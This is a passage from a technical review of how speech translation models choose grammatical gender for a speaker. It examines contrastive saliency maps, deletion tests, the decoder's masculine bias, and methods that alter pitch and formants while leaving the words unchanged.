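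The two figures add up to 1.807, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive words can't add up to more than 1. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that sums like this can occur whenever a vocabulary marks where words begin but not where they end. The 0.908 is the probability that the next word starts with "studente", which includes cases where it continues as "studentessa".

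Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction for such vocabularies:

p(word) = (product of the token probabilities) × B(after) / B(before)

B is the total probability of all tokens that can begin a new word. B(after) is its value after the word's last token, which is the probability that the word ends there. B(before) is its value just before the word's first token. Dividing by B(before) accounts for the previous word having already ended. *The Unheard Alternative* also counts punctuation as the end of a word.

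With the correction, the probability of "studente" falls from 0.908 to 0.004, because the model nearly always continued with "ssa". Without it, the chain rule gives "studentessa" a relative score of only 49.8% of the two words' combined probability, as if the model slightly preferred the masculine form. If the correction leaves the feminine form near 0.899, its share rises to about 99.6%.

In practice the correction changed little. The two methods ranked target and foil differently for fewer than ten words in the data. The flip rates (the share of surviving words that changed gender when the researchers deleted the highest-scoring regions) did not differ significantly between the methods in French, Spanish or Italian. Pimentel and Meister repeated two linguistic analyses with the correction and found that it changed the measured values significantly but not the conclusions.

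A third method, length normalization, takes the nth root of the product for a word of n tokens. This raises the score of "studentessa" to 0.948, which puts the two forms in the right order, but the results are no longer probabilities. The method's flip rate was significantly worse for French but not for the other two languages. These significance results call for some caution because the tests treated successive points on the same deletion curve as separate samples.

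### Coverage and flip rate

*The Unheard Alternative* checks its maps with the same kind of deletion test as SPES. If a map correctly marks the evidence for gender, the model's output should change from "curiosa" to "curioso" soon after the test starts deleting the highest-scoring cells.

Counting such changes comes from text classification, where *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021) defines the flip rate as the fraction of inputs for which an edit changes the classifier's prediction. A translation model doesn't choose from a fixed list of categories as a classifier does, so with a damaged recording it might use a synonym, leave the adjective out or produce an unrelated sentence. None of these outcomes shows whether the model would have changed the gender.

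*The Unheard Alternative* therefore uses two measures. Coverage is the percentage of cases in which the model still produces either the target or the foil. The flip rate is the percentage of these covered cases in which the target has become the foil. If 100 words yield 12 targets, 28 foils and 60 other outputs after deletion, coverage is 40% and the flip rate is 70% (28 out of 40).

Either measure alone could be misleading. A map that marked only silence would keep coverage high, since deleting silence would change nothing. A map that marked the sounds of the word itself might have a high flip rate based on only a few surviving cases. Deleting the regions marked by a good map should change the gender of many words while leaving the words recognizable. Coverage also helps detect the problem with patch C, because it would fall quickly if deleting most high-scoring regions made both words improbable.

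### Results for English to French

The main experiment used MuST-SHE, a collection of excerpts from TED talks. Its annotations list words that have no gender in English but need one in translation, with the correct and incorrect forms. The analysis included 975 French words that referred to the speaker. The model, a multilingual Transformer with 72 million parameters, chose the correct gender for 77.4% of feminine terms and 91.9% of masculine ones.

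The difference score produced maps that were nearly the same as the base maps, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.33 for the relative score. Random scores would also have a low correlation with the base maps, so the deletion test is needed to tell whether the relative maps are better.

With the difference score, deleting just 2% of the spectrogram reduced coverage to below 20%, or fewer than 195 of the 975 words. With the relative score, coverage was still above 30% after 20% of the spectrogram was deleted. This is strong evidence that the difference maps mostly marked regions that the model needed to produce the word at all.

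At 5% deletion with the relative score, over 70% of the covered feminine words became masculine. The flip rate for masculine words was much lower and levelled off at about 30%. *The Unheard Alternative* suggests that the model may use the masculine form by default and choose the feminine only when it finds evidence for it. If so, masculine words would often have no supporting evidence to delete. The model's training data had twice as many male speakers as female, which could have produced such a default, but the deletion test does not establish this.

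### Other languages and models

The same Transformer gave similar results for Italian and Spanish. *The Unheard Alternative* also tested smaller Conformer models for each language and a larger one, with 133 million parameters and more training data, for Spanish:

| Model and target language | Correct gender, feminine terms | Correct gender, masculine terms | Feminine flip rate | Masculine flip rate |
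|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, French | 77.4% | 91.9% | over 70% at 5% deletion | levels off near 30% |
| Transformer, Italian | 77.1% | 94.4% | over 60% at 5% deletion | not much above 40% |
| Transformer, Spanish | 80.6% | 91.4% | over 60% at 5% deletion | not much above 40% |
| Conformers, all three languages | 39.2–49.8% | 72.5–76.7% | 30–60% at 10% deletion | 30–60% at 10% deletion |
| Larger Conformer, Spanish | 53.3% | 69.5% | about 50% at 10% deletion | a little over 40% at 10% deletion |

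The relative score did better than the difference score in every setting. Across all models and languages, its correlation with the base maps was between 0.29 and 0.43, compared with between 0.86 and 0.94 for the difference score. It also had higher coverage in every setting.

The flip rates varied more. The Transformer chose feminine forms correctly much more often than the Conformers did, and it had a much larger gap between its feminine and masculine flip rates, as one would expect if it used the voice to override a masculine default. *The Unheard Alternative* suggests that the Conformers may depend less on the audio and more on earlier words or on general preferences learned from text.

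### Which cases the flip rate leaves out

The high flip rates apply to a selected group of words. Before any masking, the analysis excludes words for which the model wrote neither of the benchmark's two forms. For French, the Transformer wrote one of the two forms for about 54% of the annotated terms. Deletion then removes more cases from the calculation. If coverage of feminine words was 40% and 70% of the covered words flipped, only 28% of the original feminine words would have changed gender.

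The flip rate probably also over-represents words whose gender evidence is elsewhere in the sentence. The model can still recognize "curious" and change its ending when that evidence is deleted. But if the evidence is in the sound of "curious" itself, deleting it will probably also remove the evidence for the word, and the case will drop out.

*The Unheard Alternative* also does not report a random-deletion baseline, which would show how often words change gender when the same amount of the spectrogram is deleted from random places. Yin and Neubig included random scores in their comparison with text models, and these clearly affected the conclusions about some ordinary explanations.

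A baseline would be especially useful for the feminine words. If the model uses the masculine form by default, any damage that weakens the evidence from the voice could make it switch from feminine to masculine, even damage outside the areas the map ranks highest. The low flip rate for masculine words is also consistent with this. The Conformers' accuracy on feminine terms was close to chance or below it, so a small disturbance may have been enough to reverse many of their choices. A fair baseline would delete random patches similar in size and energy to the highest-scoring ones, since removing scattered quiet cells might have little effect on any model.

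The comparison with the difference score only partly fills this gap. It shows that deleting the regions the relative maps highlight does less general damage to the translation, but it doesn't show how many of the flips depend on deleting those particular regions.

Conti and colleagues later reported flips as a share of all the words they analysed, not just the survivors. For the same Transformer, deleting between 1% and 20% of the highest-scoring cells changed the gender of 46.8% of the French words (66.7% of feminine words and 24.9% of masculine ones). These percentages are inflated in a different way, because a word has several chances to flip as the deleted share increases. The sample was also smaller, with 355 French words instead of 975, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

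Gender is an unusually convenient case because the benchmark supplies the foil. *The Unheard Alternative* proposes using the method for homophones such as "plain" and "plane", or for the choice between formal and informal "you", where the foil is fairly obvious. Explaining errors in general is harder. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the mistakes of text-based language models by comparing the first wrong token with one that would have led the model to a correct output. They found a suitable pair for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark, and many of the mathematics errors among these remained unexplained. A speech model that mistranslates a whole clause would raise the same difficulty, because there may be no single right word to compare with.

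## What drives grammatical gender in speech translation

Researchers have often assumed that when a translation system gives a speaker the right grammatical gender, it relies on the pitch of their voice. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020), for example, names pitch as a clue to gender that is lost when speech becomes text. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti and colleagues) tests this assumption and examines two other influences: how often each gendered form occurs in the training data, and which form the decoder favours when it receives no audio.

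### The test sentences and the models

The sentences come from MuST-SHE, which Bentivogli and colleagues built from MuST-C, a larger collection of translated TED talks. In one part of MuST-SHE, speakers talk about themselves. A woman's "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" becomes "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" in Italian, while a man's becomes "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". In the other part, which Conti and colleagues left out, words such as "she" or "mom" reveal the gender of the person described.

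A linguist wrote a second version of every reference translation in which only the gendered words differ, and these pairs supply the targets and foils. A second linguist repeated the work independently. The two disagreed in about 11% of cases, all because of oversights, which they then corrected. The speakers' genders come from their public profiles. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020), which added gender labels to MuST-C, explains that assumptions about speakers' identities could have introduced further bias.

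The first results on MuST-SHE suggested that the speaker's voice affects the gender a system chooses. Bentivogli and colleagues compared a direct system, which translates from the audio, with a cascade, which transcribes the speech and then translates the text. For Italian words that should have been feminine because the speaker was a woman, the cascade wrote the feminine form 15.9% of the time and the masculine form 34.5% of the time. The direct system wrote the feminine form 26.7% of the time and the masculine form 27.2% of the time. In the remaining cases, neither form appeared. However, the two systems also differed in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the voice.

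Conti and colleagues studied one multilingual Transformer and three Conformers, one each for Spanish, French and Italian. They chose these models because they were trained only on MuST-C, which is public. They excluded articles and words for which the model produced neither the masculine nor the feminine form. This left 440 Spanish, 355 French and 357 Italian words for the Transformer, and between 309 and 453 per language for the Conformers. The Transformer was correct on 77–81% of feminine words and the Conformers on 39–50%. Both did better on masculine words.

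MuST-SHE is a subset of MuST-C, so models trained on MuST-C may have already seen the test recordings. Bentivogli and colleagues removed the test sentences from MuST-C before training their systems. Conti and colleagues used existing models and don't discuss whether the training data included the test recordings. If it did, a model might have produced some feminine forms by memorizing the recordings rather than by learning to use speakers' voices in general.

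### Frequencies in the training data

A simple explanation of gender bias is that a model writes whichever form of a word it saw more often in training. Conti and colleagues counted the masculine and feminine forms of each word in MuST-C. On average, 68% to 71% of a word's occurrences were masculine, depending on the language.

Between 85% and 92% of the Transformer's feminine outputs were the rarer form of the word, so it did not just copy the more common form. However, the masculine form is more common for about 90% of the words, so a model that ignored word frequencies would produce a similar percentage among its feminine outputs.

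The same counts allow a more direct comparison. The last two columns show how often the Transformer wrote the feminine, first for words that are usually masculine in the training data and then for words that are usually feminine:

| Target language | Feminine outputs that were the rarer form | Feminine share, usually masculine words | Feminine share, usually feminine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 of 197 (87.8%) | 43.9% | 52.2% |
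| French | 130 of 152 (85.5%) | 41.0% | 57.9% |
| Italian | 140 of 152 (92.1%) | 42.2% | 48.0% |

A model that always copied the more common form would have 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth. The two columns actually differ by only 6 to 17 percentage points (12 to 16 for the Conformers), and these differences are based on just 25 to 53 usually feminine words per language. Such small differences support Conti and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned a general tendency towards the masculine, not a separate tendency for each word.

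The counts are a rough measure of what the models could have learned, because they include every use of a word. For example, "diventata" can describe a city, since "città" is feminine, and such a sentence doesn't show how women refer to themselves.

The gender associated with a particular word still seems to matter in some cases. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido et al., 2025) examines individual errors by the same Transformer. When a woman said "As a researcher, a professor and a new parent", the model translated "researcher" as the feminine "ricercatrice" but "professor" as the masculine "professore". The voice was the same for both nouns, so a stereotype about professors is a plausible explanation. The model also used masculine forms for "goalkeeper" and "bridge builder" when the speakers were women.

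### The decoder without audio

A decoder learns what typical sentences in the target language look like, and so it has preferences of its own. To measure them, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros and compared the probabilities of the two forms. The decoder still had the earlier words of the translation. The masculine preference in the table is the masculine form's share of the two forms' combined probability, and the ranges cover the three languages:

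| Measure | Transformer | Conformers |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine preference without audio, all words | 0.74–0.81 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Same, when the full model wrote the feminine | 0.58–0.71 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Same, when the full model wrote the masculine | 0.85–0.88 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Feminine outputs that went against the decoder's preference | 70–78% | 48–53% |
| Masculine outputs that went against it | 4–7% | 23–28% |
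| Correlation between preferences with and without audio | 0.38–0.47 | 0.62–0.65 |

The Transformer's decoder favoured the masculine more strongly than the training data did, but the audio often reversed this preference. In one recording of "I have become a student", the masculine "diventato" had a share of 0.85 with the decoder alone, while the feminine "diventata" had a share of 0.99 once the audio was included. The Conformers had a weaker masculine preference, but their predictions with audio stayed closer to it.

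Conti and colleagues conclude that acoustic information can override the decoder's bias. The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because replacing the encoder's output with zeros removes the words of the sentence along with the voice. Restoring a word such as "nurse" or "engineer" may change which gender is more probable in the decoder's output, whoever is speaking. A cleaner comparison would keep the words and remove only the information about the speaker.

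The earlier words in the translation are another complication. After "Sono nata", the decoder is likely to predict "cresciuta" even without audio. This could be one reason the masculine preference was lower for words that the full model made feminine.

The masculine default also appears outside speech models and MuST-C. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) tested text-based language models on sentences with no clue to a person's gender. Llama 2 and TowerBase used the masculine about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct, which has additional training to follow instructions, used the feminine in about 25% of cases.

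### Which frequencies affect the choice

For the third analysis, Conti and colleagues made contrastive saliency maps with the relative score and then deleted the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of each spectrogram. The table shows the percentage of words that changed gender at some point:

| Target language | Transformer, all | Feminine | Masculine | Conformer, all | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
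| Spanish | 40.7 | 60.8 | 19.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 33.6 |
| French | 46.8 | 66.7 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 37.6 |
| Italian | 37.0 | 52.2 | 21.1 | 43.0 | 44.7 | 41.3 |

The difference between feminine and masculine words is much larger for the Transformer. Conti and colleagues see this as a sign of the masculine default. The results without audio support their interpretation, although they do not compare these figures with random deletion.

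The rest of the analysis mainly covers the words that changed gender, because these are the only words for which the deletion test shows that the highlighted regions mattered. This leaves out more than half of the words. Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the Transformer's remaining cases are feminine, so the results describe feminine choices better than masculine ones.

To compare frequencies, Conti and colleagues took the highest score in each frequency channel over the whole recording and averaged these values across words. The scores were highest between 350 and 2,500 Hz, where the first two formants lie, rather than between 80 and 350 Hz, which they treat as the pitch range. The peaks were at about 500–900 Hz and 1,200–1,600 Hz for masculine words, and at about 800–1,100 Hz and 1,400–1,800 Hz for feminine words. Women's formants are higher on average, so one would expect this shift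 if the peaks follow the formants.

### Why low scores in the pitch band do not rule out pitch

The model could still be using pitch, because the spacing of the harmonics in the formant range also reveals pitch. Conti and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. How much it matters depends on whether the harmonics are still distinct in the model's input. According to *The Unheard Alternative*, the Transformer receives 80 mel channels computed from 25-millisecond windows. As a rough rule, neighbouring harmonics stay distinct if they are at least twice as far apart as neighbouring mel filters. If the filters cover 0 to 8,000 Hz, that holds up to about 1,150 Hz for a 115 Hz voice and up to about 2,500 Hz for a 200 Hz voice.

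By this estimate, the spacing of the harmonics is still visible in the input at both peaks for feminine words and at the lower peak for masculine words. The harmonics of a typical deep voice would be blurred only at the upper masculine peak, at 1,200–1,600 Hz. This blurring weakens the objection for men's voices but hardly at all for women's, which account for most of the words that changed gender.

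A simpler possibility is that the peaks partly reflect where speech is easiest to recognize. Voiced speech has most of its energy at the formants, and ordinary saliency maps for speech recognition highlight F1 and F2 too. The relative score removes the evidence for the word itself only imperfectly, so some of that evidence may still contribute to the peaks.

Conti and colleagues do not claim that pitch is irrelevant, noting that the deleted regions included at least one in the pitch range in 99.9% of the Transformer's gender changes and 99.8% of the Conformers'. This is weak evidence that the models use pitch, because random deletion would give a similar result. The recordings last about 8.5 seconds on average, and the method divides a spectrogram of that length into 2,000 to 3,000 patches, so deleting even 1% removes at least 20. The pitch range takes up about 12% of the channels, so 20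 random patches would include at least one from it about 92% of the time. A 5% deletion would remove at least 100 patches and almost certainly include one from the pitch range.

The evidence therefore does not settle whether formants matter more than pitch. Answering that would require changing each separately. Conti and colleagues also conclude that altering pitch alone would not neutralize the gender of a voice. They did not test this by altering the pitch of any recording, but it may well be true, since the formants would remain.

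### The role of "I"

The maps also show when in the sentence the important sounds occur. Conti and colleagues used Gentle, a program that finds the start and end of each word in a recording, and gave each word the highest score within its interval. For the Transformer, "I" was the top word in 36–46% of the cases that changed gender. Judging from the counts, this probably includes contractions such as "I'm". Adding "my", "me" and "myself" raised the share to 43–54%.

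Words such as "was", "when" and "and" also appeared near the top of the list. Conti and colleagues found that these words were usually next to "I" and suspect that Gentle placed the word boundaries slightly wrong.

They interpret this as the model linking the gendered word to "I", much as a text model links such a word to "she" or "he". "I" has no gender in writing, but in speech it carries the speaker's voice. They call this link a form of coreference, the relation between words that refer to the same person.

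One piece of evidence is that "I" was the top word more often when the gender changed. For Spanish, it came first in 38.0% of these cases and in 25.4% of all cases. The real contrast is larger, because the second figure includes the cases where the gender changed. The published percentages imply that "I" was the top word in about 17% of the Spanish cases where the gender did not change, compared with 38% where it did. For French the figures are about 22% and 36%, and for Italian about 26% and 46%.

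This association does not show that "I" caused the change, because the deletion test removes the highest-scoring regions and usually affects several words. A more direct test would mask only "I" and compare the effect with that of masking another word of similar length and loudness.

Another possible explanation is the position of "I". English speakers often say "I" near the start of a sentence. Using a probe, Fucci and colleagues found that the speaker's gender was easiest to read from the early part of the Transformer's encoder output. Perhaps the decoder takes information about the voice from wherever the encoder has gathered it, and "I" is just nearby. "And" and "when" also tend to come early, so their high scores may not be alignment errors. Conti and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they could with sentences in which "I" comes late.

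The sound of "I" may matter too. Its long, open vowel might give a model a lot of information about the speaker. If that explains the high scores for "I", words with the same vowel, such as "time" and "like", should often score high as well. If the model relies on coreference, "I" should score higher than they do. The vowel also starts with a fairly high F1, which could explain part of the frequency pattern. The peaks in the formant range and the high scores for "I" might then both come from this vowel and not be independent findings.

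The Conformers relied on "I" much less. Words referring to the speaker ranked highest in only 15–20% of their gender changes. For Italian, the share was no higher among gender changes (19.5%) than among all cases (20.1%). "I" was still the most frequent top word in every language, but the others included content words such as "engineer", "grateful" and "scientist". Conti and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model learned the strategy and that the Transformer uses it more effectively, which would help explain its higher accuracy. This is hard to confirm with so few models, which also differ in architecture and in the number of languages they translate.

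### Newer models

Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not the best translators available, that they tested one corpus and three related target languages, and that the benchmark treats gender as binary. They chose the Transformer partly because it is unusually good at assigning gender, so other systems may well behave differently.

Results from Fucci and colleagues suggest that some models choose the masculine almost every time and so make little use of the speaker's voice, whether through "I" or anything else. They compared the Transformer with SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, which connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the text model can use. Both translated better than the Transformer overall, but SeamlessM4T chose the correct form for only 12–18% of feminine words, compared with 89–91% of masculine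 ones. ZeroSwot was right for 46–54% of feminine words and 70–78% of masculine ones.

Standard evaluations can miss this problem. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu et al., 2026) tested automatic quality metrics on 1,612 pairs of translations from MuST-SHE that differed only in gender. None of the metrics, even those with access to the audio, reliably scored the correct translation higher. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) compared six speech-capable large language models with 16 other translation systems. Its test of gender agreement, WinoST, uses clues in the words of the sentence, not in the speaker's voice.

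A recent experiment suggests that some models give more weight to the words than to the voice. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) played gender-stereotyped passages in male and female synthetic voices to five models that answer in speech. The stereotype influenced all five models' answers when they had to name the speaker's gender. The worst model was wrong 90% of the time when the voice contradicted the stereotype and 2% of the time when it matched. However, naming a speaker's gender is a different task from choosing a verb ending. The experiment tested translation only into English and in the first person, where the speaker's gender does not affect the words.

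### Whether a system should use the voice

On MuST-SHE, using the speaker's voice makes translations more accurate for women. Fucci and colleagues note that this goes against a common view in language technology that removing gender information makes systems fairer. In their comparison, the models with the least information about the speaker's gender defaulted to the masculine most often.

A voice is not a reliable guide to someone's gender. *The Unheard Alternative* warns that transgender speakers and people with vocal impairments could receive worse translations, and Fucci and colleagues raise the same concern about children. Conti and colleagues also object in principle, because inferring gender from the voice risks treating gender as a biological fact. They study the practice without recommending it. MuST-SHE does not label people with atypical voices separately, so a high average score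 on it would not show how often a system misgenders them.

One alternative is to tell the system the speaker's gender. When Bentivogli and colleagues added a gender label to their cascade's transcripts, the share of correct feminine forms in Italian rose from 15.9% to 43.0%, compared with 26.7% for the direct system. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) controls the gender of a direct system's output with additional language models, trained on separate collections of text for each gender. Both approaches require someone to supply the speaker's gender. If nobody does, a system could use gender-neutral wording, an option Conti and colleagues mention.

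Removing the cue from the audio is harder. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fairness research, explains that a recording mixes the words with the speaker's identity, accent and emotion across time and frequency. Simple attempts to remove one often damage the others. A developer who wants a system to follow a user's stated gender may therefore have to train it to ignore the voice instead of trying to filter the voice out.

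## Changing pitch, formants, timing or voice while the words stay fixed

The saliency maps don't show whether a model that writes "diventata" uses formants, pitch or both. Controlled manipulation could answer this, but the main difficulty is that most tools for altering speech change more than the intended property.

### Resampling and the phase vocoder

The simplest way to raise the pitch of a voice is to play the recording faster. Software does this by resampling the waveform, which shortens it and multiplies every frequency by the same factor. Suppose a man speaks for 2 seconds at an F0 of 120 Hz, with an F1 of 500 Hz in one vowel. Speeding the recording up by a factor of 1.25 gives an F0 of 150 Hz, an F1 of 625 Hz and a duration of 1.6 seconds. If the model's output changes, the cause could be the pitch, the formants or the speaking rate.

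A phase vocoder changes a recording's duration without changing its frequencies. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows, as for a spectrogram, but keeps each frequency's phase as well as its strength. It then rebuilds the sound with the windows closer together or further apart, adjusting the phases so that each frequency continues smoothly from one window to the next.

A common kind of pitch shifter combines the two methods. In the example, the phase vocoder first stretches the recording from 2 to 2.5 seconds, and resampling then brings it back to 2 seconds. F0 rises to 150 Hz and the timing is unchanged, but F1 still rises to 625 Hz. The pitch-shift function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, follows these steps, as its source code shows.

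The side effect can be large. A semitone is a twelfth of an octave, or about 6% in frequency, so shifting up by 5 semitones multiplies F0 and every formant by 1.33. A 17-centimetre vocal tract would then sound like one shorter than 13 centimetres. A researcher who treats the shift as a change in pitch alone will attribute any effect of the formants to pitch.

### Overlap-add

PSOLA (pitch-synchronous overlap-add) changes F0 while leaving the formants roughly where they were. *A Waveform Representation Framework for High-quality Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (2015) describes how it works. The software marks each cycle of the voice and cuts out a two-cycle segment around each mark, fading it in and out. It then places the segments closer together to raise the pitch, or further apart to lower it, and adds them where they overlap. The formants stay roughly in place because the waveform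 inside each segment, which contains the resonances of the vocal tract, does not change.

In a 100 Hz voice, the marks are 10 milliseconds apart and each segment lasts 20 milliseconds. Placing the segments 8 milliseconds apart raises F0 to 125 Hz. A second of speech then requires 125 segments instead of 100, so the software uses some of them twice. It can also slow the speech without changing its pitch by repeating segments and keeping them 10 milliseconds apart.

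Unvoiced sounds such as [s] have no cycles to mark. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) therefore recommends PSOLA only for voiced speech and a different method for changing the duration of unvoiced sounds.

PSOLA also depends on accurate pitch marks, which are harder to find in high voices. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Pitch Modification Techniques*, Drugman and Dutoit (2020) multiplied the pitch of sentences by factors from 0.5 to 2 and asked 27 listeners to compare the paper's method with PSOLA and two others. PSOLA did about as well as the paper's method for the three male speakers but worse for the two female speakers. This could be a serious problem in a study of gender, because the processing would damage women's voices more than men's.

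Software can change the formants and keep F0 by combining PSOLA with resampling. Praat, a program for analysing and altering speech, has a command of this kind, described on its manual page *Sound: Change gender*. To raise the formants by a factor of 1.1, the command first resamples the sound to raise all frequencies by that factor, then uses overlap-add to restore the original pitch and duration. According to the manual, a factor of 1.1 gives a man's voice approximately female formants. The corresponding factor for pitch is about 1.8, according to Praat's *Sound Change speaker* page.

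This method moves all the formants together, as a shorter vocal tract would. Moving F1 alone is harder. *Speaker-independent neural formant synthesis* (2023) explains that software has to separate the source from the filter, and that the separation is never perfect. After a large change, traces of the old formants remain in the source and conflict with the new ones.

### Vocoders that separate pitch from the spectral envelope

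WORLD, a widely used vocoder, splits each short stretch of speech into F0, the spectral envelope (a smooth curve whose peaks are the formants) and aperiodicity, which measures how noisy the sound is. Replacing the F0 values while keeping the envelope changes the pitch. Stretching the envelope along the frequency axis changes the apparent length of the vocal tract. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) uses WORLD in both ways, to alter prosody and speaker timbre separately.

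In practice the components are not fully independent. Software estimates the envelope from the harmonics, which are far apart in a high voice. A 250 Hz voice has only four harmonics up to 1,000 Hz, so a peak in the estimated envelope may be a harmonic rather than a formant. Drugman and Dutoit think this explains why their method, which also uses an envelope, did worse on female voices. STRAIGHT, an older vocoder with a smoother envelope, largely avoided the problem and appeared to give the best results for female voices.

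WORLD also smooths its envelope, but *A Diffeomorphic Flow-based Variational Framework for Multi-speaker Emotion Conversion* (2022) points out that the smoothed envelope still depends on F0, so changing F0 alone can leave the pitch and envelope slightly mismatched. The paper had listeners compare mismatched recordings with versions whose envelope had been re-estimated for the new pitch, and concluded that the mismatched recordings had reasonable quality. However, a neural network could still respond to a mismatch that listeners tolerate.

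In *Controllable Neural Prosody Synthesis* (2020), WORLD reached the intended pitch more accurately than the other methods tested, but it tended to make unvoiced sounds voiced. Since [z] is roughly a voiced [s], this error could change which word a model recognizes.

### Converted, generated and natural voices

Voice conversion makes a recording sound like a different speaker while keeping the words. It changes F0, formants and voice quality together, so it can show that a model responds to who is speaking, but not which property of the voice causes the response.

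Some researchers have recently looked for finer controls inside the representations that voice conversion uses. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) split the internal features of WavLM, a speech model that learns from unlabelled recordings, into a content part that varies over time and a speaker part that stays constant. They then changed one dimension of either part at a time and turned the features back into audio.

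The speaker dimension that varied most between people could move average pitch between about 100 and 250 Hz, but it also carried information about gender, and large shifts changed the speaker's perceived gender. A content dimension gave a similar pitch range without changing perceived gender, but it altered the speaking style. Shifting it too far on a low-pitched recording made the output noisy, and the pitch suddenly rose again. None of the speaker dimensions could control the formants.

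Another option is to describe the desired voice to a speech generator, using words such as "deep" or "bright". Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, tested how selectively such requests change the voice. They generated 5,940 recordings with three systems and compared each with a neutral recording that had the same text, reference speaker and random seed. "Deep" usually lowered the pitch, but one system also changed the speaking rate, the loudness and the balance between high and low frequencies.

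Zhou and Wu then looked only at recordings in which the requested change was clearly larger than random variation. Across the eight combinations of system and request with at least ten such recordings, 54.5% to 95.8% of the recordings also had a substantial unrequested change, such as a difference of 0.4 words per second in speaking rate. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two generated recordings, but several were systematic. Even a nonsense description shifted the voice in some systems. Selecting the best of three generated candidates raised the share of requests that passed every check from 4.8% to about 14%.

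Natural recordings avoid processing. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) uses recordings of people who read neutral sentences while holding a hand in very cold or warm water, and who rated their pain. This gives pairs in which the same person says the same sentence at different pain levels. But pain affects many aspects of a voice at once, and 34 of the 88 acoustic features measured were associated with it. Such pairs can show whether a model detects the overall difference, but isolating one feature still requires manipulating the audio.

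### Scoring words and properties for a speech classifier

Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, developed an early way of scoring properties of speech. They explained classifiers of English voice commands, Italian voice commands and emotions in acted English dialogues. For each recording x and predicted class y, they made n altered versions x′ and computed the relevance of the altered property:

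r = p(y | x) − (1/n) Σ p(y | x′_i)

The score is the prediction's original probability minus its average probability over the altered versions. A positive score means the alterations made the prediction less likely on average.

They shifted the pitch by up to 5 semitones in each direction, in steps of half a semitone, and changed the duration to between 55% and 145% of the original. They also added white noise at eleven levels and simulated the echo of five rooms. The English command classifier predicts an action, an object and a location. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the scores were:

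| Prediction | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Echo | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Noise also had the largest effect over the whole test set, with an average score of 0.37 for the action. Lower pitch averaged 0.12 and higher pitch 0.07. The pitch scores need careful interpretation because Pastor and colleagues used the PyTorch function that also moves the formants. As they say, it isolates pitch from timing, but it doesn't isolate pitch from the apparent size of the speaker's vocal tract.

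Their method also scores words by finding where each word starts and ends, setting that stretch of the waveform to zero, and measuring how much the predicted class's probability falls. Silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered the probability of the action by 0.545. A second version uses LIME with 1,000 random combinations of silenced words, and can capture some effects of silencing several words together. Pastor and colleagues assumed that pauses do not affect the classification, and neither version masks them. The assumption is plausible for commands but less so for emotions.

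To test the word scores, they silenced the highest-scoring words and measured the average drop in probability. For the action in English commands, the drop was 0.62 with the one-word-at-a-time scores and 0.30 with random scores. For emotions, it was 0.51 and 0.27. They also kept only the highest-scoring words and silenced the rest. The probability then fell by 0.16 for actions and 0.31 for emotions, so the evidence for an emotion seems to be less concentrated in a few words. They did not run an equivalent test for the pitch, timing, noise and echo scores.

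### Response curves instead of a single average

Averaging over alterations can hide an effect completely. Suppose a classifier gives "happy" a probability of 0.80 for the original recording, 0.95 when the pitch is higher and 0.65 when it is lower. The average for the altered versions is also 0.80, so the calculated relevance of pitch is 0, even though pitch affects the prediction.

Pastor and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reporting the effects of raising and lowering pitch separately. In their emotion results, raising the pitch of 50 recordings classified as "sad" made that class slightly less likely on average and lowering the pitch made it slightly more likely, so a combined score would have been close to zero.

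The score for each direction is still an average over ten sizes of shift. For one speaker's "What am I gonna do, huh?", the classifier gave "sad" a probability of 0.98. The score for higher pitch was 0.17, but the largest shift lowered the probability by 0.38, to 0.60. Most of the effect came from shifts of 3 semitones or more, and the smaller shifts lowered the average.

The score also depends on which alterations the researcher includes. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) used the same "bedroom heat" recording in a preliminary version of the paper, released under the same title. In that version, higher pitch scored 0 for the location, compared with 0.33 in the later one. The speed scores were the same in both. The preliminary version does not give its pitch range, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

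A response curve avoids these problems by showing the model's output at each size and direction of change. The original recording is in the middle, with lower values of the property on one side and higher values on the other. Pastor and colleagues published heatmaps that contain this information, and these would work better as the main result, with the average as a summary. Plotting individual recordings as well as their mean shows whether opposite responses cancel out in the mean.

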